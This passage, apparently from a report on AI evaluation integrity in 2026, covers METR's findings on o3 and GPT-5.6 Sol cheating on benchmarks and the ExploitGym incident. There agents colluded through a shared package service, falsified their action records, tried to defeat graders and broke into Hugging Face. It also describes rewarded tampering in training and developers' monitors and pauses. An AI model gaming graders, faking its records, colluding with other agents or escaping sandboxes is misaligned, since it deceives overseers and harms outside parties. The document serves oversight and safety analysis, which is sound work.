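METR suspects that the visible grader explains part of the gap. RE-Bench shows the model the entire scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of doing so. But RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and they use different agent software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of visibility. The attacks on Terminal-Bench tasks are better evidence because the same model was far more successful with access to the grader's code, although those agents were told to attack.

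The 0.7% may be too low, because METR's detection methods missed cases. On RE-Bench, reviewers inspected unusually high scores. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so METR had another model read the HCAST runs and then checked its flags by hand. When METR tried both methods on the same older runs, both caught the same two hacks, the model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one more. METR also read every run on three groups of RE-Bench tasks and found many more attempts. Most of these had failed, so a score check could not catch them.

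Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR tested four added instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. When told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, o3 still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as research with real consequences. Misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain these plans, since o3 answered "no" all ten times it was asked whether its plan for the graphics-processor task matched the user's intention.

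METR advised developers to use a monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring code, instead of punishing the model for each detected hack. Xiaomi and IQuest Research later adopted versions of this approach.

### One model, three measurements

By June 2026, cheating could make a measurement almost useless. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

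METR (2026) ran these tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

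| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | (outside the reliable range) |

The first method assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and the last assumes that it could. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

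A developer who finds cheating in a training run has the same three options: give the rollout no reward, drop it from the update, or keep the reward. An evaluator can publish results for all three, but the developer has to choose one.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

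In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing from honest work, which is why Gans and Holden want to give agents some credit for stopping.

Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages, which did not isolate its users from one another. Agents noticed traces of one another's activity there and began leaving messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and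 about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents that run at the same time can communicate through a service they all use, even if the grader is separate and each rollout gets a fresh container.

### The check the agents expected

Agents on the message board developed a cheat that worked for every task in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation. They worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag without exploiting anything. METR believes submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent got its flag.

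The agents did not know this. Under their instructions, any method other than the intended one would count as failure. They had also concluded from the ExploitGym research paper that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat it. They tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to attack, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading process. METR saw no general method succeed in the period it examined.

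The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. If METR is right, protecting the answers would not have been enough, because the agents were also looking for descriptions of the grader and records of earlier runs.

Expecting a check seems to have kept the agents from relying on a cheat that would have worked, but it also gave them a reason to attack their own records. It is unclear what they would have submitted. Many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped abruptly early on July 12, probably because something outside the runs ended them.

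The message board also weakened deterrence. Some agents believed they were disqualified because they had already seen the flag for their task, and others had little of their budget left. Agents in both groups agreed to experiments that could ruin their own runs but would show other agents how the environment reacted. The deterrence inequality treats each rollout separately and assumes that an agent caught tampering is worse off for it. An agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by testing a defence, and if it can report the result, other agents learn which kinds of tampering go undetected.

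### Altered records

METR and Redwood reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made the record differ from what happened, for example by showing a command that never ran. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent remove an earlier entry, but they can't rule out subtler changes.

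The transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the 7% is not a general rate of tampering.

OpenAI also reports that agents tried to manipulate their records, but says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That fits METR's finding only if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. METR assumed that a grader checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript.

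Whichever account is right, a developer has to know which copy of the record the monitor reads and whether the agent's environment supplies any part of it. BenchShield, for example, reconstructs an agent's commands from its tool calls, which are the part of the record these agents learned to falsify. Zarov and colleagues keep their command logs outside the sandbox, but that alone doesn't help if the agent can falsify an entry before it reaches the log.

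The agents openly described their attempts at deception in their chain of thought, with no apparent effort to disguise them. METR doesn't know why, but suggests that the agents may have learned to ignore the possibility of a grader reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it.

### Alerts that did not stop the run

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to communicate. The staff on call decided the run did not have to stop.

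On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents had a new message board running the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

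Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on July 20, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from testing a monitor on an incident its designers already knew about. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run, which did not happen in June.

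### Tampering that earned a reward

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed training rollouts from the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library and could test its work only by sending inputs to a hidden reference version. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the reference, gained access to the original and copied it. The copy earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

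Another agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the website had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a positive reward. A grader that checks only the final state, like those in CUA-GYM, rewards this the same way as legitimate work.

OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the infrastructure became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. Most of the cheating involved leakage from public websites or version history. Agents had also learned during training to leave messages for one another in shared services. The measured increases come from OpenAI's own classifiers, which no outsider has checked, but they connect the incident to rewards the model received in training.

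Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In three of them, internet access had mistakenly been left open in an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic suggests that training environments that reward cheating, or can't be solved without it, were at least partly responsible for the incidents.

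### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed the shared package service from its research sandboxes. It now runs high-risk or untrusted code in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the second layer should still contain it. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing other services that several sandboxes can reach.

Both companies now monitor more runs while they are in progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system:

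1. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces.
4. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

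This adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The half-hour limits may be too long to stop an agent that can do damage in minutes. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff don't respond.

If Anthropic's new classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic previously relied largely on the environment's configuration, and generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

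For reinforcement learning, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. This is difficult because a rollout that ends early normally loses its reward, so even a classifier meant only for containment can act as a penalty. The training experiments show how models adapt to penalties.

Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to check that every task has a solution, to state in the prompt what the agent may not do, and to have the model try to escape the sandbox under supervision before the evaluation starts. Checking that every task had a solution would have removed much of the pressure to cheat in ExploitGym.

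Both companies try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. A monitor may read the reasoning, but the graders that determine the reward should not, or the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well. Developers could then lose a way to detect reward hacking. In 2025, METR wrote a classifier to detect reward hacking in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 stored queries. The flagged examples that METR reviewed did contain reasoning about hacking. METR also attributes some of the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour to keeping the chain of thought out of the reward.

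The policy is easy to break by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that misconfigured software had included the chain of thought in the training of some models. The company has since added technical barriers. Even strict separation may not be enough. Work by Drori and colleagues suggests that supervising only the output can also make the reasoning less informative.

### Pauses and rollbacks

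Some of these changes interrupted training:

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, but it discarded part of a training run | 3 days of training |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | about a month |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training in higher-risk environments | several weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
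| OpenAI, from September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes in its code addressed to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic rolled the model back to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments. A rollback can remove what the model has learned, whereas screening only keeps flagged rollouts out of later updates.

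During the freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and resumed using them only after repairs. Before the freeze, it had been creating environments faster than it could check them. In some cases, monitors had correctly flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive. A more accurate detector would not have solved the problem in these cases, as with OpenAI's alert in June.

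Reward tampering doesn't fully explain the pauses at OpenAI. In August, the company was also responding to signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two weeks, and many other workloads had to wait until it had moved them to secured environments.

### What outsiders could check

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, most of which resembled ones METR had proposed earlier. The questions did not cover the May training events, the break-ins at OpenAI itself after July 13, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for much of the reading. They found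 that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. Similarly, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

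METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not unique, but the count is not a rate. A company that monitors more closely and publishes more will appear to have more incidents. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data.

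In September, another research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a configuration error, which led to the 11-day pause. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across the boundaries meant to separate them. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

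The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 without internet access. On October 22, METR and Redwood disclosed further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
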